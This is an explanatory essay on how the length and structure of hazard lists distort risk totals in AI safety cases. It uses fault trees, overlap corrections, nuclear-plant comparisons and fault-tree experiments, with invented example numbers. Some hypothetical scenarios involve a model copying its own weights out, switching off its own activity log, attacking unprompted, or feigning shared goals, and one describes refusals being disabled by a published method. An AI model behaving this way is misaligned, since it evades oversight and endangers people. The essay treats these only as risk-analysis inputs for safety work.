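# How listing hazard scenarios distorts risk totals in AI safety cases

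## Why a risk total should not depend on how finely hazards are listed

Assessing the risk of an advanced AI system means judging how likely it is to cause serious harm and how bad that harm would be. Developers do this before they release a model, and some regulators ask to see the result. Assessors usually list the ways harm could come about, estimate how likely each one is, and then draw a conclusion about the whole system. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have worked this way for decades, and the AI field has borrowed much of their vocabulary.

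The chance that a system causes a disaster is the same whether someone describes the possible disasters in four lines or forty, but the estimated risk total often changes with the length of the list. This is a problem when the decision to sell a model depends on that total.

### The documents and their vocabulary

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account, arguing that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tried. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose systems.) *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI safety cases tend to argue from tests at release, whereas in older industries the case rests on hazards that engineers have identified,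 assessed and written down since the design stage. If the list of hazards is flawed, the argument built on it will be flawed too.

Hazard analysis is the systematic search that produces the list of hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes several techniques for it. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a system. For example, applying "more" to an AI agent's file permissions leads the team to consider what happens if the agent gets wider access than anyone intended. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team considers how each part of the system could fail.

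The results go into a risk register, a running record of the risks found and, ideally, the assumptions and methods behind them. One row of an AI company's register might read "agent switches off its own activity log; unlikely; security team responsible".

A fault tree starts from the top event, the overall harm whose probability the analyst wants, and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the top event is that a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leave the company. Outside hackers could take them, an employee could take them, or the model could copy itself out. Any one of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an "or" gate. An "and" gate joins conditions that must all hold, such as a stolen password and a disabled alarm. The length of a list causes problems mainly at the "or" gates, where the analyst combines alternatives.

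Each alternative is a scenario, meaning one listed way the harm could happen. The idea goes back to Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario (what can happen), its likelihood and its consequences. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) keeps all three and adds a time horizon, since a probability means little without knowing whether it covers a day or a century. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a moderately resourced criminal group that uses a model to harvest email addresses and write malware and phishing messages, and then holds small firms to ransom.

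### Why anyone wants a total

After listing scenarios and their probabilities, a company still has to decide whether to release the model. Many industries make such decisions using a risk threshold, which is a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The company estimates the risk and compares it with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, it adds safety measures and estimates again.

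AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Koessler and colleagues think this is the right practice for now because risk estimates are so unreliable, but they want risk thresholds to help decide where the capability thresholds go. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that goes further and sets a numerical objective. Under it, the risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Showing that a system meets such an objective requires a risk total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) likewise defends putting numbers on AI risk, partly because decision makers can then set and enforce concrete limits. But according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the field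 has no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires an overall judgement. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code must determine whether each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and may proceed with a model only if they are. They must also develop scenarios for each risk, but the chapter requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate".

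In practice, developers' own frameworks still mostly judge risks one at a time, and Ziosi and colleagues find that the step of combining them is often "absent or left implicit". One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), places a model in the critical tier if it would "uniquely enable" any one of the company's threat scenarios, without summing risk across them.

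Judging each scenario separately doesn't stop the risk total from depending on how hazards are listed. US rules for commercial rocket launches used to limit the risk from debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Koessler and colleagues point out that the permitted total barely changed, since three times 30 is 90. They conclude that the fewer scenarios a threshold covers, the stricter it should be. If the regulator had kept separate limits and let a launch company split "debris" into two hazards with 30 in a million each, the permitted total would have risen by a third without any change to the rockets.

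The launch limits count expected casualties, as the FAA's 2014 proposal of the same title states, and expected casualties can be added across hazards as long as each casualty counts toward only one hazard. Adding the probabilities of scenarios can overstate the chance that at least one happens, because two scenarios can both happen.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for saying that reported totals depend on the list, and shouldn't, runs as follows.

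1. Total risk is the probability that at least one scenario occurs.
2. Refinement, which means replacing one scenario with several narrower ones that together cover exactly the same cases, leaves that event unchanged.
3. Refinement does change the estimates that people give, or the sum that an analyst computes from them.
4. So the reported total partly reflects the list.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. For scenarios S₁ to Sₙ, total risk is P(S₁ or S₂ or … or Sₙ). This equals the probability of the top event only if the list is complete, which in practice requires a residual category for causes nobody has named. Some assessors instead use "total risk" to mean expected harm, which weights each outcome by how bad it is. The argument still holds, because relabelling the routes to a disaster doesn't change the expected number of victims either.

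Premise 2 is a matter of logic. If S₁ happens exactly when at least one of S₁ₐ, S₁ᵦ or S₁ᵧ happens, then replacing S₁ with those three cannot change the probability that something on the list happens. The new entries must, however, cover "exactly the same cases" as the old one. Dividing "outsiders steal the weights" into theft by criminals, by states and by any other outsider is a refinement. Adding theft by an employee is not, because the old label never covered it, so the total may rightly rise. Real lists seldom correspond closely enough to make this easy to check. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, observe that different methods of building scenarios can yield different sets for the same problem.

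Premise 3 is the empirical premise, and the one to challenge for anyone who disputes the conclusion. The premise is that either the sum can go wrong because an analyst adds the probabilities of overlapping scenarios, or the estimates themselves can change because people tend to judge a hazard more likely once its description names its parts.

If two lists cover the same cases but give different totals, at least one total is wrong, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The longer list may have inflated the risk, or assessors using the shorter one may have overlooked much of what its broad labels covered.

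### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a model that is good at hacking. The top event is that, within a year of release, someone or something uses the model to carry out a cyberattack that does at least a billion dollars of damage. All numbers below are invented.

The assessors first estimate the probability of the hazard as a whole at 2%. They then consider four scenarios, which differ in who causes the first such attack: a criminal group, a state-backed group, any other person, or the model acting without anyone's instruction. The scenarios are mutually exclusive, because only one attack can be the first, and they cover every case. A list with both properties is a partition, and its probabilities should add up to the total. When a colleague later asks for more detail, the assessors divide each of the first two scenarios into three by the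 sector in which the attack begins.

| Who causes the first attack | Four scenarios | Eight scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 1.0% | 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.5% |
| State-backed group | 0.8% | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2% |
| Any other person | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| The model, on nobody's instruction | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Sum | 2.8% | 3.7% |

So the same people, considering the same model, have produced risk totals of 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.7%. If the company's threshold is 3%, the total is below it with the list of four and above it with the list of eight, even though nobody has retested the model or changed a safeguard.

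A limit on each scenario has the opposite flaw, because it favors longer lists. If the company dropped the 3% threshold and instead required every scenario to stay below 0.9%, the list of four would fail because the criminal group is at 1.0%. The list of eight would pass because none of its scenarios exceeds 0.6%, even though its estimates sum to more. A developer that faces a limit on the total therefore has some reason to keep its list short, and one that faces limits on single scenarios has a reason to make it long. Koessler and colleagues already worry that thresholds will tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. A company could do this inconspicuously through its choice of list, and an honest team could do it by accident.

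Koessler and colleagues propose that, for now, risk thresholds inform decisions, so that crossing one might mean notifying the board or running further tests. Even with these milder consequences, the length of the hazard list would determine which models get extra scrutiny.

### Telling learning from distortion

A good objection to premise 3 is that dividing a hazard into parts makes people think about each part, and they may notice something they had missed. An assessor who gave criminal groups 1.0% might, on reaching the line for hospitals, remember that many hospitals run old, unmaintained software. Raising the estimate from 1.0% to 1.5% would then be an improvement, and a rule against it would remove the main benefit of hazard analysis. Premise 2 does not resolve this objection, because it holds the event fixed while the assessor can still learn more about it.

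To separate learning from the effect of the format, an analyst can ask the assessors again for the probability of the undivided scenario after they finish the detailed list. The information is then the same for both estimates, and only the division differs. If the assessors now say 1.5% and can point to the fact that changed their minds, they have learned something, even if they once knew the fact and had forgotten it. If they still say 1.0% for the whole while their three parts sum to 1.5%, they are giving two probabilities for one event on the same evidence, and the extra 0.5 percentage points come from the format. Mixed results are likely. For example, a revised answer of 1.2% would suggest 0.2 points of learning and leave 0.3 unexplained.

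However, people like to look consistent, and some will raise their second answer just to match their own sum. A stricter version of the test tells a new group of assessors about the hospital software and shows them only the undivided scenario. If the fact justifies the higher figure, it should raise their estimate too. Another check is to divide the scenario differently, say by the attackers' motive instead of the sector, and into a different number of parts. Assessors who have learned nothing new should arrive at about the same sum. If the sum rises with the number of parts, the increase comes from how the scenario was divided.

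None of this establishes that the undivided estimate was any good to begin with. Assessors can pass the test and be consistently wrong.

### Three ways for a total to go wrong

The example's scenarios were chosen to be mutually exclusive, so adding their probabilities is correct, and the gaps between 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.7% must come from the estimates. When scenarios can happen together, addition counts some futures twice and overstates the total, even if every estimate is perfect. An analyst who knows how much the scenarios overlap can correct this common error without consulting the assessors again. If the way hazards are listed shifts the assessors' judgement, the error is harder to correct because it is in the estimates themselves.

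The third error is omission, which usually lowers the total because a scenario adds nothing to the sum if it is neither listed nor covered by a residual category. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that catalogues of AI risks can seem more complete than they are, and add that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of.

These errors can offset each other, so a total may look reasonable by luck. Suppose that the assessors use the detailed list but forget the last two scenarios, "any other person" and the model acting alone. The six remaining lines sum to 2.7%, which is below the 3% threshold, so the model passes. A reviewer might then notice that the parts look inflated and restore the first two scenarios to 1.0% and 0.8%. The total drops to 1.8%, which is less than the assessors originally gave for the whole hazard, because two scenarios are still missing.

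## When adding scenario probabilities gives the wrong total

The chance that at least one of two scenarios happens depends on how often they happen together, as well as on their separate probabilities, so adding those probabilities can give the wrong total even when every estimate on the list is right. If two scenarios each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 2% if they never happen together and 1% if neither ever happens without the other.

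For a list of any length, the total risk can't be lower than the probability of the most likely scenario or higher than the sum of all the scenarios' probabilities. For eight scenarios at 0.6% each, the total could be anywhere from 0.6% to 4.8%, and better estimates of the eight probabilities would not narrow that range.

### Formulas for at least one scenario happening

For two scenarios A and B, the exact formula is

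P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Futures in which both happen count once under A and again under B, so the last term takes one of the two counts away. With three scenarios, subtracting every pair removes too much, and the formula has to add back the probability that all three happen. Mathematicians call the general pattern inclusion-exclusion:

P(S₁ or … or Sₙ) = Σ P(Sᵢ) − Σ P(Sᵢ and Sⱼ) + Σ P(Sᵢ and Sⱼ and Sₖ) − …

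where the sums run over all single scenarios, all pairs, all trios and so on. This is exact however the scenarios relate to each other, but it is hopeless for long lists. Eight scenarios need 255 terms and forty need more than a trillion, and someone has to supply a number for each.

Analysts therefore often keep only the first sum, which engineers call the rare-event approximation. It is an upper bound, and it equals the true total when no two scenarios can coincide, as in a partition. It is also close when the scenarios are few, rare and independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of the others. Two independent scenarios at 1% each sum to 2%, and the exact answer is 1.99%. At 30% each, they sum to 60%, but the exact answer is 51%. The error also grows with the number of scenarios. A hundred independent scenarios at 1% each sum to 100%, but the chance of at least one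 happening is 63%.

If the scenarios really are independent, there is an exact formula that needs no joint estimates:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P(S₁)) × (1 − P(S₂)) × … × (1 − P(Sₙ)).

One way to combine scenario probabilities is to multiply the chances that each scenario doesn't happen and subtract the product from one. The result never exceeds 100%, but it is slightly too low for mutually exclusive scenarios (2.77% instead of 2.8% for the four kinds of attacker in the earlier example) and too high, sometimes by a lot, for scenarios that tend to happen together.

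*Can We Trust PSA?* (Epstein and Rauzy, 2010) gives a small example. (PSA is probabilistic safety assessment, the nuclear industry's name for this kind of analysis.) A system has six components, each with a 10% chance of failing, and it breaks down if any three fail. Adding the probabilities of the twenty possible trios, 0.1% each, gives 2%, but the exact answer is 1.585%. Subtracting the probability that both trios fail, for every pair of trios, and making no further corrections gives a lower bound of 1.009%, which is no closer. The independence formula gives 1.98%, hardly better than plain addition, because many of the trios share components and so aren't independent.

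Adding scenario probabilities overstates the total risk by a factor equal to the average number of scenarios that happen when at least one does. This is because the sum equals the expected number of scenarios that happen, while the true total is the probability that at least one happens. If a year with any of the listed scenarios would normally have only one, adding is fine. If it would normally have three, the sum is three times the true total. Assessors can at least discuss how many scenarios would happen together, even when nobody could estimate 255 joint probabilities.

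### Eight scenarios with one cause

AI hazards often share a common cause, a condition that makes several scenarios possible at once. Suppose a developer lists eight kinds of attack that criminals could carry out with its model, but only if the model stops refusing dangerous requests. There is a 2% chance that someone publishes a way to switch off those refusals within the year. If that happens, each attack has a 30% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. (These numbers are also invented.) Each scenario then has a probability of 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6%, so an assessor would be correct to write 0.6% on all eight lines.

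Adding the eight attacks' 0.6% probabilities gives 4.8%, and treating the attacks as independent gives 1 − 0.994⁸, or about 4.7%. Both figures are too high because every attack depends on someone publishing the same method, which has a 2% probability. If the method is published, each attack independently has a 30% chance of succeeding, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94.2%. The correct total is 0.02 × 0.942, or about 1.9%. A company with a 3% limit would wrongly reject the model if it used either of the first two figures.

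The independence formula barely helps here because it corrects only for the overlap expected if the attacks were unrelated. Under that formula, the chance that two given attacks both succeed is 0.006 × 0.006, or 0.0036%. The real chance is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.18%, which is fifty times as high.

Adding more attacks of the same kind makes the gap wider:

| Scenarios on the list | Sum | Independence formula | True total |
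|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 4.8% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 16 | 9.6% | 9.2% | just under 2% |
| 200 | 120% | 70% | just under 2% |

The true total can never exceed 2%, however long the list gets, because every scenario on it needs the same 2% event.

Taking inclusion-exclusion one or two steps further does not fix the total. With eight scenarios, subtracting the pairwise overlaps lowers the total from 4.8% to −0.24%, which is a valid lower bound but a useless one, since a probability cannot be negative. Adding back the three-way overlaps raises it to 2.8%, and it takes two more steps to get within 0.05 percentage points of the correct answer.

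At 0.6% each, the eight scenarios look rare enough to add. Epstein and Rauzy warn that the rare-event approximation becomes unreliable when the basic probabilities in a model are above about 1%, and all eight are below that. The warning applies only once someone lists the cause separately, because the calculation then includes a probability of 30%.

Earthquakes pose the same problem for nuclear engineers because they are rare but can break many components at once. In *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities*, Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026) multiply the earthquake's frequency by the probability that the reactor core is damaged if the earthquake happens. A crude but conservative shortcut sets that probability to one, so the total equals the earthquake's frequency. In the AI example, the shortcut would give 2%, which is much closer to the truth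 than 4.8% and takes far less work. Bäckström and colleagues object that the shortcut is often too pessimistic for earthquakes and hides which safety measures matter most.

The shortcut also works only if the cause is necessary for every scenario. Suppose each attack could also succeed by another route, with probability 0.1% in years when the refusals held. The total would then rise to about 2.7% for eight scenarios and almost 20% for 200. So before capping a total at the probability of the cause, an assessor should check that none of the listed scenarios can occur without it.

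### Reducing a fault tree

Fault-tree analysis has a standard procedure for lists that overlap. Take the theft of a model's weights as the top event, and suppose three colleagues have each contributed a route:

1. An outsider has a stolen password, and the alarm is off.
2. An employee has taken a bribe, and the alarm is off.
3. An outsider has a stolen password, a server lacks its latest security update, and the alarm is off.

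Each route is an "and" gate, and an "or" gate joins the three. The conditions are basic events, which the analyst doesn't break down further. This example assumes they are independent, with probabilities of 10% for the stolen password, 5% for the bribe, 50% for the missing update and 20% for the alarm being off. Multiplying along each route gives 2%, 1% and 1%, so adding them gives 4% for the top event.

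A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of its events would make it insufficient. The first correction is to delete every cut set that contains another one. The third route isn't minimal because it contains the first, a stolen password and a silent alarm, so whenever the third happens, the first has happened too. Deleting the third route lowers the sum to 3%.

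For a large fault tree, a computer finds the minimal combinations of events that cause failure, meaning those with no unnecessary events. A common method converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, which takes the basic events one at a time and branches on whether each happens. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) explains that simply collecting the combinations that lead to failure can leave some that aren't minimal. The algorithm it describes compares the two branches at each event. If a combination causes failure even when the event doesn't happen, the algorithm removes that combination from the branch where the event does happen, because the event isn't needed for failure.

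The two remaining cut sets still overlap, since both need the alarm to be off. The independence formula gives 2.98%, which ignores the shared alarm. The diagram gives the exact answer. The alarm is off in 20% of futures, and the top event can happen only in those. Someone has stolen a password in 10% of them, and an employee has taken a bribe in 5% of the rest. The total is therefore 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 2.9%. Adding the paths' probabilities is safe here because no future can follow two paths through the diagram.

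The exact total does not depend on how the tree is drawn. A state of the world specifies which basic events happen, and this determines whether the theft happens. The total is the combined probability of all the states that lead to theft. Two analysts may arrange the gates differently or enter the same route five times, but if the same states lead to theft in both trees, the trees have the same minimal cut sets and the same total.

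Splitting a basic event works the same way. Suppose the analyst replaces "stolen password" with "password obtained by phishing" and "password bought from a criminal". This divides some states into smaller ones without moving any from safe to unsafe, so the exact total stays at 2.9%. The new probabilities must be consistent with the old one, though. If phishing and purchase each have a probability of 6%, and both happen in 2% of futures, the chance of at least one is still 10%.

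The simple sum is less stable, even after the analyst has deleted the redundant routes. The tree now has three minimal cut sets, with probabilities of 1.2%, 1.2% and 1%, which add up to 3.4%, compared with 3% for the coarser tree. The sum would have stayed at 3% if the two ways of getting a password had been mutually exclusive. To keep the total from changing when the tree is refined, the analyst also needs to account correctly for any remaining overlap.

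### Finding the shared causes

All of this depends on the tree showing that the same alarm appears in both routes. If one colleague writes "alarm off" and another writes "monitoring unavailable", software will treat them as two unrelated events, and even an exact calculation will miss the overlap. Bäckström and colleagues show algebraically why multiplying probabilities gives the wrong overlap when two groups of cut sets share an event. The shared event raises the probability of both groups, so they coincide more often than the product of their probabilities implies, and a formula that uses the product subtracts too little.

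Analysts therefore search the cut sets for basic events with something in common, such as a supplier or a power source. Lambert (1975), in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, already included a check for common failures among the steps that follow finding the minimal cut sets. When analysts find a shared condition, they give it a single name and enter it wherever it applies. They then estimate how likely the condition is, and how likely each attack is if the condition holds, instead of estimating only how likely each attack is.

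*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. It recommends Bayesian networks, among other tools. These are diagrams showing how the probability of each event depends on other events. They are more flexible than fault trees, but someone still has to notice the common cause and include it.

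### Approximate and exact totals for nuclear plants

Epstein and Rauzy (2005 journal version listed in Open-PSA's *Bibliography*) measured how much the approximations matter in a real model of a Japanese nuclear plant that has lost its outside electricity supply. The model follows 181 accident sequences, each a different series of safety system successes and failures. They calculated every sequence with both standard cut-set software and binary decision diagrams.

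The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007) records Epstein's presentation of the results to a committee of American reactor-safety advisers. The standard method's estimates were too high for 128 sequences and too low for 53, nine of them by between 50% and 100%. The two methods also ranked the sequences differently.

The sum over a complete list is an upper bound, but many results were too low. One reason is that there are too many cut sets to keep, so the software discards those whose probability is below a cutoff. Epstein and Rauzy give the example of a program that keeps a thousand cut sets at one in a billion each and drops a million at one in a hundred billion each. The dropped sets have ten times the total probability of those it kept. The standard method also has trouble with safety systems that work as intended, which the sequences include alongside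 the failures.

These counts show that errors were common but don't measure how serious they were. A committee member asked whether the largest percentage errors were in sequences too improbable to matter much, and Epstein couldn't remember. He also reported that in another comparison, the two methods gave almost the same figure for core damage when all the sequences were added up. He knew of no mathematical reason for the agreement and called it "fortuitous".

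Another case from the same meeting gives cleaner evidence about overlap. Epstein's group studied the largest accident sequence in an American plant's model. They compared the sum of the 462 cut sets that the standard software had found with an exact calculation, and both calculations ignored the systems that worked. The sum was about seven in a million, and the exact figure was four in a million.

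More recent results from the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland suggest that the errors are largest for earthquakes. In *Comparison of MCUB and MCS BDD Fault Tree Solution Algorithms*, Zvoncek and Nusbaumer (2018) replaced the independence formula for minimal cut sets with a method based on decision diagrams. The estimated frequency of core damage fell by a third, from 1.55 to 1.03 per million years. The part due to earthquakes fell by 43%, and the part due to ordinary operating disturbances by only 5.5%. Random faults in single components are usually very improbable, so their cut sets rarely occur together, but an earthquake can give many components a high chance of failing together. The new method also changed how the model handled systems that work, so overlap may not explain the whole drop.

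The distortion affected priorities as well as the total. Earthquakes made up 63% of the plant's estimated risk before the change and 52% after it. A manager using the older figures might have spent too much on earthquake protection and too little on other risks.

Exact calculation is not feasible for every model. Han (2024), in *A hybrid approach of partially applying BDD for seismic PSA quantification*, notes that decision diagrams still cannot solve the large fault trees of nuclear plants, and recommends the diagrams as a supplement for earthquake models. AI hazard lists are much smaller. An assessor with eight scenarios and one or two common causes can work out the exact total on paper, so the rare-event approximation saves little effort.

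Correcting for overlap can make a total less accurate if the list has gaps. At the 2007 meeting, Epstein discussed a proposal to discard the small cut sets as usual and calculate the rest exactly. He pointed out that this is guaranteed to give the lowest answer of the available methods. For the Seabrook plant's service-water system, the cutoff had excluded so much that even the simple sum was about ten times too low, and removing the double counting would have lowered it further. An AI developer who corrects an incomplete list for overlap takes the same risk.

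### Adding expected harms

If each scenario causes separate damage, the expected harms can be added even when the scenarios share a cause. Suppose each of the eight attacks would kill 1,000 people in a different city. Each adds 0.006 × 1,000 = 6 expected deaths, for a total of 48. This total is correct even though the sum of the probabilities, 4.8%, greatly overestimates the chance of disaster. Counting a year with two attacks twice is right for expected deaths because twice as many people die.

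Suppose instead that all eight attacks are ways of shutting down the same power grid, and that a shutdown kills 1,000 people however many attacks contribute to it. The expected number of deaths is 0.0188 × 1,000, or about 19. Adding the eight lines would still give 48, because it counts the same deaths more than once. The extreme case is human extinction, which can happen only once. If several scenarios on a list end in extinction, an assessor who multiplies each probability by the world population and adds the results counts the same catastrophe several times.

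Many real cases are in between. Two cyberattacks on one hospital do more damage than one, but probably less than twice as much. The assessor can still add the lines if each includes only harm not included in the lines above it. The American launch limits depend on the same condition.

A correct expected total can also hide how the harm is distributed. In the example of the eight separate cities, expected deaths are 48 whether the attacks share a cause or are independent. If they are independent, a year with at least one attack has a probability of 4.7% and averages about 1,020 deaths. With the common cause, such a year has a probability of 1.9% and averages about 2,550 deaths. The chance of three or more attacks in a year is about 0.9% with the common cause and 0.0012% without it. If the attacks share a cause, assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of at least one attack and,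 in this example, understates the chance of three or more by a factor of more than 700.

### Safeguards that fail together

A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its output and monitor how people use it, hoping that one safeguard catches what another misses. A fault tree joins these safeguards with an "and" gate, because harm requires all of them to fail. A shared cause makes them more likely to fail together, so treating them as independent underestimates the risk.

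*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) illustrates how large the error can be with ten hypothetical safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

Real safeguards should fall somewhere between those extremes. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven general conditions under which a technique might fail. The techniques include training on human ratings, having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and altering a model's internal representations. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, models that learn early in training to pretend to share human goals, and developers who are unwilling to make the sacrifices that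 safety requires. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable differences between them. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure failure rates, so it gives a reason to doubt that safeguards fail independently but no number to use in place of that assumption.

Engineers have rough ways of estimating how often components fail together. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (Bedford and Cooke, 2001) covers several models for dependent failures, the simplest being the beta-factor model. It assigns a fixed fraction of each component's failures to causes that disable all its copies at once. Suppose two alarms each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each alarm's failures come from a shared cause, both fail about 0.11% of the time, roughly eleven times as often. Plant records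 can help engineers estimate that fraction. For AI safeguards, an assessor would mostly have to guess it, but guessing a tenth is still more cautious than implicitly assuming zero.

Because real scenarios combine both kinds of gate, one total can contain both errors. Suppose criminals are certain to attempt eight attacks, and each attempt must get past the same three safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. An assessor who assumes independence everywhere gets 0.1% for each attack and about 0.8% for the list. But suppose half of each safeguard's failures come from one shared weakness, which has a probability of 5% and defeats all three. Then the chance that at least one attack succeeds is at least 5%. Ignoring the overlap between the attacks would by itself make the total too high, but the assessor's total is still less than a sixth of the true risk.

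## Experiments on fault trees with branches removed or split

An exact calculation can correct for overlap between scenarios, but not for estimates that shift with how the list is written. Psychologists have looked for such shifts by showing people different versions of the same fault tree. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978; 2012 reprint) reports the best-known of these experiments, which concern a car that won't start.

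### The car that won't start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the instructions and results of an experiment in which participants studied a fault tree showing the reasons a car might fail to start. They then estimated, for every 100 trips delayed by a starting failure, how many delays each reason caused. The estimates had to add up to 100. The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch, "All Other Problems", was the residual category.

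One group of 93 people saw the full tree. Two smaller groups of students saw "pruned" trees, each with three branches removed and the residual category still in place. The researchers later repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

Cars still break down in the ways that a pruned tree omits, so the delays blamed on the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems". The first pruned tree omitted starting, ignition and mischief, to which people who saw the full tree had assigned 19.5, 14.4 and 5.1 delays out of 100. "All other problems" should therefore have grown by the sum of these, from 7.8 to 46.8.

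| Delays out of 100 | Laypeople, full tree | Laypeople, first pruned tree | Laypeople, second pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, first pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | about 23 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
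| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| What "all other" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |
| Number of people | 93 | 29 | 26 | 13 | 16 |

The residual category grew only to 14.0. With the second pruned tree, it should have reached 61.1 but reached only 22.7. It therefore received 16% of the missing delays in one group and 28% in the other, and the rest went to the branches still shown.

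The first of these groups answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist. Deleting the three branches from the full-tree answers and scaling the rest up to 100 gives 43.2 for the battery, 31.6 for fuel, 12.4 for the engine and 12.8 for everything else. The group's actual averages were 43.2, 30.9, 11.6 and 14.0. The same calculation fits the second pruned tree less well. It gives 16.7 for everything else, six points below the actual answer, so those participants did make some allowance for the missing causes.

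Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing delays into the residual category, compared with 16% for laypeople who saw the same pruned tree. The two groups of mechanics had only 29 people in total, so the exact figures mean little. But in the first experiment of a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased, though they still failed to adjust fully.

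A student might put too little under "all other problems" because he has never heard of a starter motor, but a mechanic with 15 years' experience knows that ignition systems fail. The mechanics who saw the full tree attributed a quarter of all delays to the ignition. Those who saw the pruned tree presumably knew as much about ignition failures, but still put too little under "all other problems" to account for them.

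These numbers are all people's estimates, not counts from repair records. The experiment compares estimates for each pruned tree with other people's estimates for the full one, so it shows that the estimates are inconsistent but not which are accurate. Laypeople and mechanics also disagreed about the full tree, with one group attributing 26 delays to the battery and the other 41.

### One branch shown as two

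Fischhoff and colleagues also split one branch of the tree into two component branches. People judged that branch more important when it was split than when it appeared whole. The two branches covered the same causes as the original, so the split should have made no difference.

Extra detail had much less influence. The researchers added detail to the whole tree in one test and to only some branches in another, and both changes had small effects. A more detailed tree might, for example, list loose terminals and a weak charge under "battery", but participants would still give one number for the battery as a whole.

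These results count against the claim that longer lists always inflate the risk. But the result for the whole tree is weaker evidence if people are dividing up a fixed total of 100. If the added detail made every cause seem twice as likely, the shares would stay unchanged and the experiment would show no effect. Adding detail to only some branches is a fairer test, because their shares could have grown at the expense of the others, and they barely did.

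Together, the two findings suggest that the number of separate lines matters more than the number of words. If so, an assessor who writes three examples under "attack by a criminal group" and asks for one probability is less likely to distort the total than one who asks for three probabilities and adds them. But this inference rests on a few experiments about cars, and later work on support theory, a general account of how descriptions affect judged probability, found that naming the parts of an event can raise even a single estimate.

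### Shares of a fixed total

In the main experiment, participants divided 100 delays among the branches, so a delay added to one branch had to come out of another. They could not change the total, even if they thought cars fail to start more or less often than the researchers assumed. The results therefore show how people divided the delays among causes, but not whether they would misjudge the total.

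Most people who fill in a risk register have no such constraint. They write a probability on each line, and the total is calculated from those entries. Suppose that the total risk from an AI system is 2%, that its causes divide up as laypeople divided the car failures, and that the scenarios are mutually exclusive. If someone removes the equivalents of starting, ignition and mischief from the list, and the assessors judge the remaining named scenarios correctly, those scenarios will add up to about 1.07%. The residual category should hold about 0.94%. If it receives only 30% of what it should, as it did with the first pruned tree, the assessors will report a total of about 1.35%, which is a third too low.

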